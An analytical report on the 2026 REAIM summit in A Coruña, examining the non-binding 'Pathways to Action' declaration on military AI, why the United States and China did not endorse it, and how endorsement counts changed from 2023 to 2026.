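# The United States, China and the 2026 A Coruña Declaration on Military AI

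## What happened in A Coruña

On 4 and 5 February 2026, delegations from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). It was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. On the second day, 35 of the 85 governments endorsed "Pathways to Action", a set of non-binding recommendations. They included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from the summit. It was the first REAIM summit at which neither superpower endorsed the final text, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore.

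### Military AI and why governments worry about it

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it is far from the front line. In the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)*, the hosts listed predictive maintenance (software that estimates when a part will fail), supply planning, personnel management, mine clearance and disaster relief alongside cyber operations and weapons. Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence staff, gave a practical reason for wanting these technologies. He said new technology partly makes up for a shortage of equipment and above all of people, whom he called the hardest resource to acquire. Revista Española de Defensa, the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, printed his speech with its account of the summit, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026).

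The arguments at REAIM mostly concern software that plays a part in the use of force. A decision support system gives commanders information or recommendations, such as a list of possible targets, and leaves the decision to them. One example is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes and NATO uses. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and marks possible targets for officers to examine. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives into it without anyone approving the individual strike. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ermert, 2026), a report from A Coruña for the German technology site heise, lists both Maven and Harpy among the systems that armed forces already use.

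In practice it can be hard to say how much a human decides. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, gave the summit the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. In his speech, published by the Dutch government as *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026), he described 117 smuggled drones, trained to recognise strategic bombers, that navigated autonomously, identified their targets and struck. He did not mention whether operators approved the strikes, which determines whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon.

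Officials from two of the endorsing countries disagreed about requiring a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in each decision to fire. López Calderón called this a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement for Spain's forces. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told Ermert that the rule was outdated and no longer held even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that assign responsibility along the whole chain of command and throughout a system's life.

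Governments say they fear accidents, miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to Waldersee's summary. An accident might occur when software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one and someone fires on it. The training data may be poor, or an enemy may have tampered with it, a risk that a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre raised at the summit. Miscalculation occurs when leaders act on a mistaken understanding of what the other side is doing. Either can lead to escalation. A government may mistake an accidental strike for a deliberate one and retaliate, and if both sides rely on fast systems, officials have less time to find out what happened.

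Accidents and errors of this sort are already a concern. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), a commentary on the summit from a US-based law and security forum, drew on the war in Gaza, where Israeli forces have used decision support systems to identify, track and engage targets faster. It cited a UN special rapporteur's June 2025 report on the use of AI tools there with limited human oversight. According to the commentary, Israel's long-standing methods of intelligence gathering and targeting also played a critical part in the civilian toll, so the software's effect cannot be isolated in this case.

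### How REAIM works

REAIM has no founding treaty. Governments volunteer to host its meetings, and earlier hosts help. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the 2026 meeting with the city council and the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, which has its headquarters in A Coruña. The Netherlands and South Korea were co-hosts. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has advised each host (UNIDIR, 2026). The Dutch government had also set up an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which published its recommendations in September 2025.

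"Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026) describes REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative". Companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups may attend, propose sessions and speak in them, but only governments settle the final text, and the published list of endorsers contains only states. Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS*. A little over half of those invited came, and Russia stayed away.

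Attendance figures vary with what each source counted. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), reported more than 1,500 registered participants and more than 80 delegations, including international organisations. Ermert reported 1,200 participants, and the defence ministry's magazine reported more than 1,000. The figure of 85 countries comes from Reuters and from *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026), a notice from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

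Work on the outcome document started long before the summit. During 2025 Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan, held five regional consultations to hear what governments had done about military AI and what they wanted next. Afina (2026) summarised the results for UNIDIR in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. The Dutch government said in a paper on file with the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate) that it had offered to help Spain reach a final declaration with broad support. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a Just Security preview from the day before the summit opened, said that ministers would finalise the text in a high-level segment on the second day while public sessions continued for everyone else. A closing session would then announce the document and the states supporting it.

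Governments can add their names to the list after the meeting, and several did. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' running list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later showed 45 names.

The recommendations did not need a majority, so Ermert's statement that they "did not achieve a majority" is arithmetically correct but may mislead. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed autonomous weapons for years, decisions require consensus, so one objecting government can block a text. In REAIM, a government that objects stays off the list, and the document goes ahead without it. The hosts can therefore publish something more specific than a consensus body would allow, but they lose the states that dislike it.

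### What a government takes on when it endorses

States that endorsed the declaration declared political support for it. No parliament has to ratify it and it creates no new legal duty, though newspapers usually write that states "signed" it, which makes it sound like a treaty. The wording is also mild. The endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow the recommendations, several of which are qualified further. For example, states should "consider" risk assessments and share information on their policies "where consistent with national security". The text provides for no inspections, compulsory reports or penalties. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, called the REAIM documents "not enforceable" and their typical commitments common sense.

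A defence ministry could endorse the declaration and then skip a recommended risk assessment without breaking any law, unless another rule already required the assessment, as is sometimes the case. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and protects civilians, applies to armed forces whether or not they use AI and whether or not their government endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it, but their existing legal duties still apply.

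An endorsing government takes on political exposure, because allies, opposition parties and journalists can compare what its forces do with the text. RSIS treated endorsement as a measure of how far states are willing to support limits on military AI. It is a rough measure, because a government may refuse a document for its wording, sponsors or timing while agreeing with much of it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side had explained how this would work.

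### The two days

On 3 February, before the summit opened, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which runs the GC REAIM secretariat, held an expert workshop with a Canadian think tank on who is responsible for a military AI system at each stage from design to use. According to HCSS (2026), participants looked for the points where responsibility passes from one group to another and oversight may lapse.

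Bad weather disrupted the opening on the morning of 4 February. Defence Minister Margarita Robles was due to speak, but her plane had to land in Santiago de Compostela, González (2026) reported in *Robles defends the military use of Artificial Intelligence with an “ethical component”*. Her deputy, Amparo Valcarce, and the head of Spain's intelligence service also missed the ceremony. A general read out Valcarce's speech, in which she argued that the summit should be a forum for application as well as reflection, and López Calderón gave the main address. Robles arrived later and told reporters that AI was essential to the armed forces but that ethics mattered greatly in difficult times. She also met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, Mauritania and North Macedonia.

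The first plenary covered artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and human control over both. Much of the discussion was about how slowly armed forces buy AI compared with how quickly it develops, and the panel recommended shortening the buying process. Just Security called this shortsighted because the slow procedures exist partly to check that a system is safe and does what its makers promise.

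The summit then split into parallel sessions. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), the hour-by-hour programme, lists up to six at once, on subjects including autonomous weapons, AI and nuclear weapons, cyber operations, staff training and vehicle maintenance. Companies also demonstrated their products at an exhibition, where Navantia, Spain's state-owned shipbuilder, showed a digital system for running services aboard ships.

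On the second morning, senior officers from Spain's army, navy and air force discussed what they wanted from AI. They agreed that it should support decisions and that nobody should treat its recommendations as binding orders. Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares was due to close the summit, but the storm over Galicia forced his plane to return to Madrid. The digital minister, Óscar López, was also on board. The group photograph in The Diplomat in Spain's *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* (2026) does not include Albares. Alberto Ucelay, a director general at the foreign ministry, closed the summit in his place. Ucelay argued that no country could face the new challenges alone and asked that the summit's conclusions inform debates at the United Nations.

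Among the other speakers, Brekelmans declared REAIM "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said it was at a turning point now that the UN had begun its own work on military AI. Denise Garcia, a member of GC REAIM, wanted binding law on autonomous weapons and a ban on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

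The hosts had scheduled half an hour for the final statement at three in the afternoon, about four hours after the closing ceremony was due to begin. By the end of the day, 35 countries had endorsed the declaration. The foreign ministry's press release of 5 February described the summit as the world's largest debate on military AI, but omitted the number of endorsements and the declaration's title.

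The United States and China both sent small delegations. Horowitz and Kahn, two American researchers listed as speakers, wrote that both were "substantially smaller" than in Seoul in 2024. They gave no figures, and the Spanish accounts do not break attendance down by country. Part of the drop may be because Spain had told governments that the general format was "1 + 2", apparently a head of delegation and two others. That format would not explain why the United States also played a smaller role. It had helped to drive the first two summits, but Just Security had warned beforehand that it would not do so this time.

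Individual Americans and Chinese still took part in the side sessions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sat on a panel with Kahn and a retired Indian general to discuss confidence-building measures, which are voluntary exchanges meant to keep rival armed forces from misreading each other. According to CISS, she explained China's positions on the risks of military AI and described an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on the subject that her centre runs with the Brookings Institution.

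## What the declaration says

"Pathways to Action" has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are a preamble, and the other 21 are recommendations under four headings: legal frameworks and general practices (paragraphs 8–12), measures within each country (13–21), measures between countries (22–24), and work with industry, academia and civil society (25–28). The previous outcome document, the Blueprint for Action that REAIM (2024) produced in Seoul, set out principles for military AI. Just Security said it gave little detail on how to carry them out, and the organisers in A Coruña wanted the new document to provide that detail.

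Waldersee reported for Reuters that the 35 governments had committed themselves to "20 principles", but the published text has 21 recommendations. It is unclear how Reuters counted. The Blueprint has 20 numbered paragraphs, but that may be a coincidence.

### The preamble

The declaration lists the benefits of military AI before the risks. It says AI can keep soldiers out of danger, improve the protection of civilians and help commanders make better decisions sooner, if armed forces apply it appropriately. The risks it names are miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. Evidence for the benefit to civilians is limited. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the final report of the expert commission GC REAIM, found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. The report describes AI as more promising for humanitarian tasks such as locating civilians,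 finding safe corridors and delivering aid.

The declaration mentions autonomous weapons only in paragraph 3, which notes that government experts are discussing them under the CCW. It therefore sets no limit on such weapons, which is one reason some campaigners want a treaty. The same paragraph refers to a report by the UN Secretary-General and two General Assembly resolutions on military AI. It omits the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the Blueprint had acknowledged. Work under the US-led declaration stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security.

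In paragraph 4 the endorsers "take note" of GC REAIM's report, which in diplomatic usage means that they acknowledge it without approving it. HCSS, the commission's secretariat, nevertheless presented this as proof of a direct contribution to policy.

In paragraph 7, the endorsers declare that the time has come to put the principles of 2023 and 2024 into operation, and they "invite" states, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations to act. Each of the next 21 paragraphs completes that sentence, so even the recommendations that begin with a firm verb such as "ensure", "conduct" or "maintain" are only invitations. Those that begin with a softer verb, such as "consider", "encourage" or "promote", have little force. In paragraph 20, for instance, the endorsers invite states to encourage clear chains of command.

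### Law, responsibility and human judgement

Under paragraph 8, armed forces should comply with applicable international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, throughout the life of an AI system. This adds no new rule. Under paragraph 9, governments and companies should plan for responsible use from the start, an approach known as "responsible by design". For example, an army that wants software to recognise vehicles in drone footage would decide before signing the contract which vehicles the software must tell apart, how often it may be wrong and how an operator can overrule it. GC REAIM favoured this approach because users can seldom fix a system's basic flaws.

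Paragraph 10 keeps states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", responsible for what happens, in order to avoid "accountability gaps". Such a gap could arise if software labelled an ambulance as an enemy lorry and a crew fired on it. The operator might blame the software, the commander might blame the operator, and the manufacturer might reply that the army used its product in conditions nobody had tested it for.

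GC REAIM explained that existing law covers much of this. A state is responsible for the acts of its forces even if software influenced them. Operators can be prosecuted for war crimes, but the prosecutor must prove their state of mind. Commanders are responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. GC REAIM warned against extending this last rule to machines, because it concerns authority over people. International law imposes no direct liability on manufacturers. The declaration does not change any of these rules.

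Paragraph 11 concerns AI assurance, the work of establishing that a system is reliable and secure enough for its task. The endorsers list familiar difficulties, including unintended bias, cyberattacks, manipulated data and outputs that nobody can explain. They also want stakeholders to prepare for AI that develops faster than the methods for checking it, and they give artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Neither term appears in the Blueprint or in the Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague. Including them has little practical effect, because the endorsers propose no test for such systems and don't say when an armed force should stop using one.

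In paragraph 12, on human decision-making, the endorsing states wrote that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". They wrote that the degree of human involvement should depend on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Some accounts have described this paragraph inaccurately. For example, *US and China Refuse to Sign AI Warfare Pact* (Singh, 2026), an article for the education company upGrad, reported that the states had affirmed principles on "human control", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration.

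An officer who reads a list of suggested targets and thinks about each one is exercising judgement. Control also requires the means to act on that judgement, such as enough time to reject a target or a way to stop the weapon. A CCW negotiating draft of May 2025, which GC REAIM cited, included both in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment & control". The A Coruña declaration mentions context and judgement but not control. It also ties judgement to decision support systems, which by definition leave the decision to a person. Only its looser sentence about appropriate involvement can apply to autonomous weapons.

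One reason to let human involvement vary is that a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning an air strike on a city usually have much longer. GC REAIM observed that with older weapons, too, human involvement depended on the task. But paragraph 12 sets no minimum level of involvement, so an armed force could cite context to justify almost any arrangement.

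Having a person present does not guarantee judgement. The commissioners feared that people would become "rubber stampers" for fast and complex systems. They described automation bias, in which users accept a recommendation uncritically even when other evidence contradicts it, and anchoring bias, in which a first machine estimate, perhaps of civilian casualties, skews later decisions even after new data have shown it to be wrong. Commanders who rely on software for long enough may also lose the ability to weigh civilian harm against military gain themselves.

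### What armed forces should do at home

Paragraph 13 deals with some of this through training. Operators and commanders should learn what a system can and cannot do, and go through a structured familiarisation phase before they use it in operations. Relevant personnel should also take part in developing and testing it.

Under paragraph 14, states should "consider" assessing the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before they use it. They should repeat the assessment when the system, its surroundings or the threat changes. For example, an army might assess how software trained to spot artillery in open country would perform in a city, where a crane can resemble a gun barrel. If the enemy began using decoys, the army would have to assess the software again. The word "consider" is strangely weak here. GC REAIM pointed out that militaries always assess the risks of their systems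 and thought AI should be no exception.

Testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) check that a system works as intended in its intended use. In paragraph 15, the endorsers ask for robust TEVV, in proportion to the expected benefits and risks, and for each system to be linked to the "defined use cases" for which testers have validated it. This would be a real constraint if armed forces followed it. For example, a drone whose recognition software had passed tests only in a desert by day would not be cleared for use in a snowy forest at night.

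The endorsers also want these checks written into procurement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) describes procurement as the bridge between a military's strategic needs and its operational capabilities. A ministry has the most leverage over a supplier before it pays, and could make satisfactory test results a condition of the contract. Such testing takes time, however, and speakers at the summit's first plenary wanted to shorten procurement. GC REAIM went further than the declaration on testing. It recommended more frequent checks for systems that continue to learn in use, and enough investment to give commanders as much confidence in AI as in comparable equipment without it.

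The wording on legal reviews is firmer. Under paragraph 16, states should "conduct" them for AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare. In a legal review, a government checks whether its forces can lawfully use a weapon before they do so. For a drone that selects its own targets, lawyers would ask whether it can tell soldiers from civilians where the army plans to send it, and what it does when a soldier surrenders. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, so for them paragraph 16 largely repeats that duty.

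Software makes legal review harder because an update can change a weapon after lawyers have approved it. The law can change too, so GC REAIM wanted legal audits after deployment that account for new case law, norms and treaties. It also doubted that weapons reviews alone would be enough now that companies develop so much of the technology.

Paragraph 17 is about protecting data, including from terrorists. An enemy could make the software mistake tanks for lorries by slipping mislabelled pictures into its training set. This technique is called data poisoning.

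Under paragraphs 18 to 20, armed forces should keep audit trails, document a system throughout its life and have a procedure for reporting incidents. These measures should help investigators reconstruct a decision and find out who made it. GC REAIM specified that an audit trail should contain the model's settings, its training data, software patches, its outputs and the points at which people intervened. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could see which version of the software was running, what it recommended and who approved the strike. If the log also recorded times, they could see whether the approval came after four seconds or twenty minutes.

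Procedures, rules of engagement and the design of operators' screens should also keep people accountable. A clear chain of command might mean a written order that names which officer may activate a system, which one approves its targets and which one can call it off. The endorsers suggest that states also consider digital forensics (recovering evidence from electronic devices) and clear processes for reviewing operations afterwards.

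The last domestic measure, in paragraph 21, is a national contact point, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". This official would help government departments coordinate, put responsible practices into effect and cooperate with other countries. If the army and navy bought similar software, for instance, the officer could ask both to apply the same tests. The declaration does not specify the officer's powers, which might range from circulating guidance to stopping a purchase, depending on the country.

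### What governments should do together

Paragraph 22 is a single sentence on developing shared understandings of what AI does in different military applications. This matters because two ministries may both call a weapon "autonomous" when one means it steers itself and the other means it chooses whom to attack.

Paragraph 23 lists voluntary confidence-building measures. States could share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review. They could also visit each other's facilities, or hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. Information-sharing and visits are subject to national security, and visits must also be "feasible".

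The endorsers also propose "considering" arrangements for communicating in a crisis. For example, if a navigation fault sent an armed drone across a border, the defence ministry responsible could call an agreed number and explain before the neighbour retaliated. The call would work only if the neighbour believed the explanation, which is one argument for holding the seminars and exercises beforehand. According to Afina, the regional consultations before the summit had also covered crisis management and incident response.

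Under paragraph 24, states should help each other build expertise, especially in developing countries. The proposals include regional centres of excellence, directories of contacts and technology cooperation. Before buying a system, a government with few AI specialists could use a regional centre to learn how others test theirs.

### What they ask of companies and universities

Under the final four paragraphs, states should support joint research on making AI secure and reliable, including interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The paragraphs contain no duties for companies, but states should tell their national industries about the three REAIM documents and invite companies to deal early with problems in user interface design. Future REAIM hosts should work with industry to turn the principles into practical guidance.

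Governments need companies for this because companies have much of the technical knowledge, but companies also have a commercial interest in the rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the danger that international policy on military AI will come to serve the firms it is meant to guide. The declaration includes no safeguard against this, such as a requirement that participants disclose their contracts. GC REAIM, which relied less on goodwill, wanted states to encourage voluntary compliance but also to use procurement contracts to make suppliers show early on how they had reduced risks.

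### What changed after Seoul

Most of the practical measures develop ideas from the Blueprint, which often promised only further discussion. The table compares the wording on the main subjects.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Encourage effective review procedures | Conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
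| Testing | Discuss testing protocols | Put testing into policy, doctrine and procurement; tie systems to tested uses |
| Training | Discuss training programmes; staff should understand outputs | Train operators and commanders before operational use |
| Records | Continue to improve traceability | Keep audit trails and report incidents |
| National AI officer | Not mentioned | Encourage states to appoint one or an equivalent |
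| Data | Discuss rules on collection, storage, exchange and deletion | Protect data against theft and tampering |
| Uses needing most attention | Weapons, combat decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare, information operations | No list |
| Use of force | Measures relating to human judgement and control | Decision support should not replace human judgement |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control and involvement | Not mentioned |

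The new text is more useful to a defence ministry that wants to know what to do. The added detail may have reduced support for it, since Afina told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. On data, however, the new text is narrower. The Seoul text raised the question of how armed forces gather, exchange and delete data, while the new one deals mainly with data security.

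The largest deletion concerns nuclear weapons. The Blueprint stressed that humans should keep control of, and stay involved in, every step that matters for "informing and executing" a decision to use such weapons. The word "informing" extended the clause beyond the launch order to, for example, software used to warn a president of incoming enemy missiles. RSIS (2025) identified the clause as one of three points in the Blueprint from which states could develop norms. China did not support the Blueprint, mainly because of this language, according to Just Security. The clause appeared only in the Blueprint, since the earlier Call to Action had not mentioned nuclear weapons.

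RSIS found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. In 2025 all of them voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. RSIS's inference from these states' interests is reasonable, but it does not explain why the United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 with the clause in it. China did not endorse the declaration even with the clause removed.

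The declaration also drops the Blueprint's reference to human control over the use of force. That reference was prominent enough that *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), a report by the German broadcaster DW, quoted it. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still lists "appropriate human judgment and control" on its summits page among the principles that emerged from the discussions. Endorsers can argue that the older language still stands, because paragraph 7 builds on both earlier documents and paragraph 26 asks states to promote them. A government that endorsed only the 2026 text could reply that it never accepted that language.

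"Pathways to Action" also omits some less noticed passages from earlier REAIM texts. The Blueprint warned against using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, called for keeping dangerous military AI from "irresponsible actors", and gave an assurance that work on responsible AI would not hamper research and innovation. In The Hague, REAIM had gone further and recognised that a state that adopts AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage. The last two passages might have appealed to governments that worry about what they could lose through restraint.

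### How much of the commission's advice survived

GC REAIM had worked on its report for sixteen months. Its chair was Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. The 17 commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, as well as Denise Garcia and Michael Horowitz, who both spoke in A Coruña. Ministries from six countries, among them all three hosts of REAIM summits, commented on drafts. GC REAIM made five core recommendations:

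1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans should keep control of the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with training and rigorous TEVV.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society.
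5. Set up a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

The February 2026 RSIS commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu found only two of these in the declaration. It found the recommendation on law and ethics in paragraphs 8 to 10, and the one on national policies in paragraphs 12, 15, 19, 20 and 21. The nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network are missing.

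The nuclear recommendation was less strict than its title. In the explanation below it, GC REAIM accepted national policy declarations, which are usually not binding, as an alternative to an international agreement. The recommendation was also narrower than the Blueprint's clause because it covered the decision to authorise use but not the information behind that decision. The commissioners noted that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States had all already made some such commitment. Its omission from the declaration therefore does not show that these five governments reject human control over nuclear weapons. They may object to accepting it in a document that many other states helped write.

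Harjani and Liu attributed the absence of the dialogue and the expert network to cost, because states are wary of new bodies they would have to maintain. GC REAIM had suggested starting with a yearly REAIM meeting, which might later be held within the UN. The endorsers address "upcoming REAIM hosts" in paragraph 28 but name no country and set no date. Paragraph 24 keeps some possible parts of the expert network, such as knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, but no centre to connect them.

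The declaration draws on more of the commission's work than the count of two out of five suggests. In addition to its core recommendations, the commission gave detailed advice for each stage of a system's life, and the declaration's passages on audit trails, incident reporting, risk assessment and after-action reviews all have counterparts in that advice. Ermert judged that the declaration reflects the commission's work in part. The declaration omits much of the detail, such as what an audit trail should contain, and weakens some of the advice. For example, the commission wanted states to publish national strategies and testing standards for military AI, while the declaration asks them to share "appropriate information" on their policies, where national security allows.

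## Who endorsed it, and how support changed from 2023 to 2026

The number of governments endorsing "Pathways to Action" rose from 35 when the summit closed on 5 February 2026 to 40 by 26 February, when RSIS published its commentary. By early July it had reached 45, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' running list had the same number of names. The ministry heads that list "As of today", so the total may have risen since. The list is alphabetical and gives no endorsement dates, so it is hard to tell which ten governments joined after the summit, but they do not include the seven countries that Reuters named as endorsers on the closing day.

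Waldersee wrote in that Reuters report that "around a third" of the countries attending had agreed to the declaration, but the figures in the same report, 35 out of 85, come to 41%. With 45 endorsers the proportion would be 53%, provided that all ten latecomers had sent delegations to A Coruña. In February, most of the governments present had not endorsed the text, but that may no longer be true.

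### The three summits compared

| | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–16 February 2023 | 9–10 September 2024 | 4–5 February 2026 |
| Host | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore | Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea |
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Governments attending | About 77 | 96 | 85 |
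| Endorsers | 57 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
| Endorsers as a share of attendance | About 74% | 64% | 41% at the close, 53% by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The attendance figure for The Hague is the least certain in the table. Courthouse News reported on the closing day that twenty attending nations had not signed. Adding them to the 57 endorsers gives about 77, but a few governments may have changed their minds that evening or endorsed without attending.

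The figure of 96 countries at the Seoul summit comes from a Reuters report in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024). The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61 supporters and "over 90" governments at the ministerial round table. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also gives 96 countries present and 61 endorsing, but only 30 not endorsing, which leaves five unaccounted for. If only 91 governments took part, the share that endorsed was 67% instead of 64%.

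Published totals for the same document often differ, mostly because journalists and researchers round them. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 countries and territories that endorsed the Call to Action. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gave the number as 60. An RSIS commentary co-written by Harjani gave it as "more than 50" in February 2026, and Harjani wrote "nearly 60" in July. Only the DutchNews figure is inconsistent with 57, and it is probably rounded.

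Late endorsements are a less likely explanation for the differing 2023 counts. They were possible, since the Call to Action ended by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, but they should have made the official total higher than the totals in the first press reports, and it is lower. The Dutch government's page for the list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), is dated the summit's closing day, and the count was still 57 a month later in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

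The Blueprint also ended with an invitation to other states, but The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which reproduces the text, already gave the total of 61 on the evening the Seoul summit closed. A Coruña is the only case where late endorsements clearly explain the different totals.

The totals of 57 and 61 date from the day each summit ended, or very soon after, while the total of 45 includes five months of additions. The fairest comparison is between the first counts, which fell from 61 at Seoul to 35 at A Coruña, or by 43%. Using the July figure of 45 reduces the fall to 26%, but that favors A Coruña, because nobody seems to have published an updated total for Seoul.

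Lower attendance explains only part of the fall in endorsements. Eleven fewer governments came to A Coruña than to Seoul. If the same share of them had endorsed the text as in Seoul, there would have been about 54 endorsements by the closing day, 19 more than there were. Late additions reduced that gap to nine.

The share of attending governments that endorsed had already dropped between The Hague and Seoul, from roughly three quarters to under two thirds, while the number of endorsements rose by four. More governments came to the second summit, and many of the additional ones did not endorse. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, was relaxed about this at the time, telling Reuters in remarks carried by DW that the organisers would "never have the whole world on board". Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the delegations present had largely backed the first two documents, which fits the percentages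 for both summits but not for A Coruña.

The number of endorsing governments is also a poor guide to how much military AI they own. The 45 endorsers include Iceland and Panama, which have no armies, but not the United States or China, which have the two largest military budgets in the world.

### What the United States and China did before 2026

The United States had endorsed both earlier texts. China had endorsed only the Call to Action, and is on the official Dutch list for 2023. A likely source of the mistaken belief that China has never endorsed a REAIM text is Waldersee's Reuters report, which says that at the summits in The Hague and Seoul around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", endorsed a "blueprint for action". That sentence merges two documents and is accurate only for the second. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts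 out*, Lee's 2024 Reuters report, correctly counted China among the endorsers of the earlier text.

The 2026 declaration was therefore the second REAIM outcome document in a row that China did not endorse, and the first that the United States did not. Harjani's statement that both countries "failed to endorse a REAIM outcome document for the first time" is true of the two together but not of China alone. China had also attended the Seoul meeting, where its government delegation took part in the ministerial dialogue and then declined to support the text, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

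Fewer of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have endorsed each successive text. All of them except Russia endorsed the 2023 text, as GCSP noted. The United States, Britain and France endorsed the 2024 text, and only Britain and France endorsed the 2026 one. Russia has endorsed none of the three. South Korea did not invite it to the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine.

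### Who stayed, who left and who joined

South Korea's foreign ministry announced the total for 2024 without naming the 61 states, so only the endorsers at The Hague in 2023 and A Coruña in 2026 can be fully compared by name. Of the 57 states that endorsed in 2023, 33 were also on Spain's 2026 list of 45, and 24 were not. The other 12 states on Spain's list had not endorsed in 2023.

| Region | Endorsed in 2023 and 2026 | Endorsed in 2023 only | Endorsed in 2026 but not 2023 |
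|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Britain, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Serbia, Slovakia | Albania, Austria, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Ukraine |
| Türkiye and the Caucasus | Armenia, Georgia, Türkiye | Azerbaijan | None |
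| Americas | Canada, Chile, Ecuador | El Salvador, United States | Panama |
| Asia and Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | China, Malaysia, Mongolia | Pakistan, Philippines |
| Middle East | None | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen | None |
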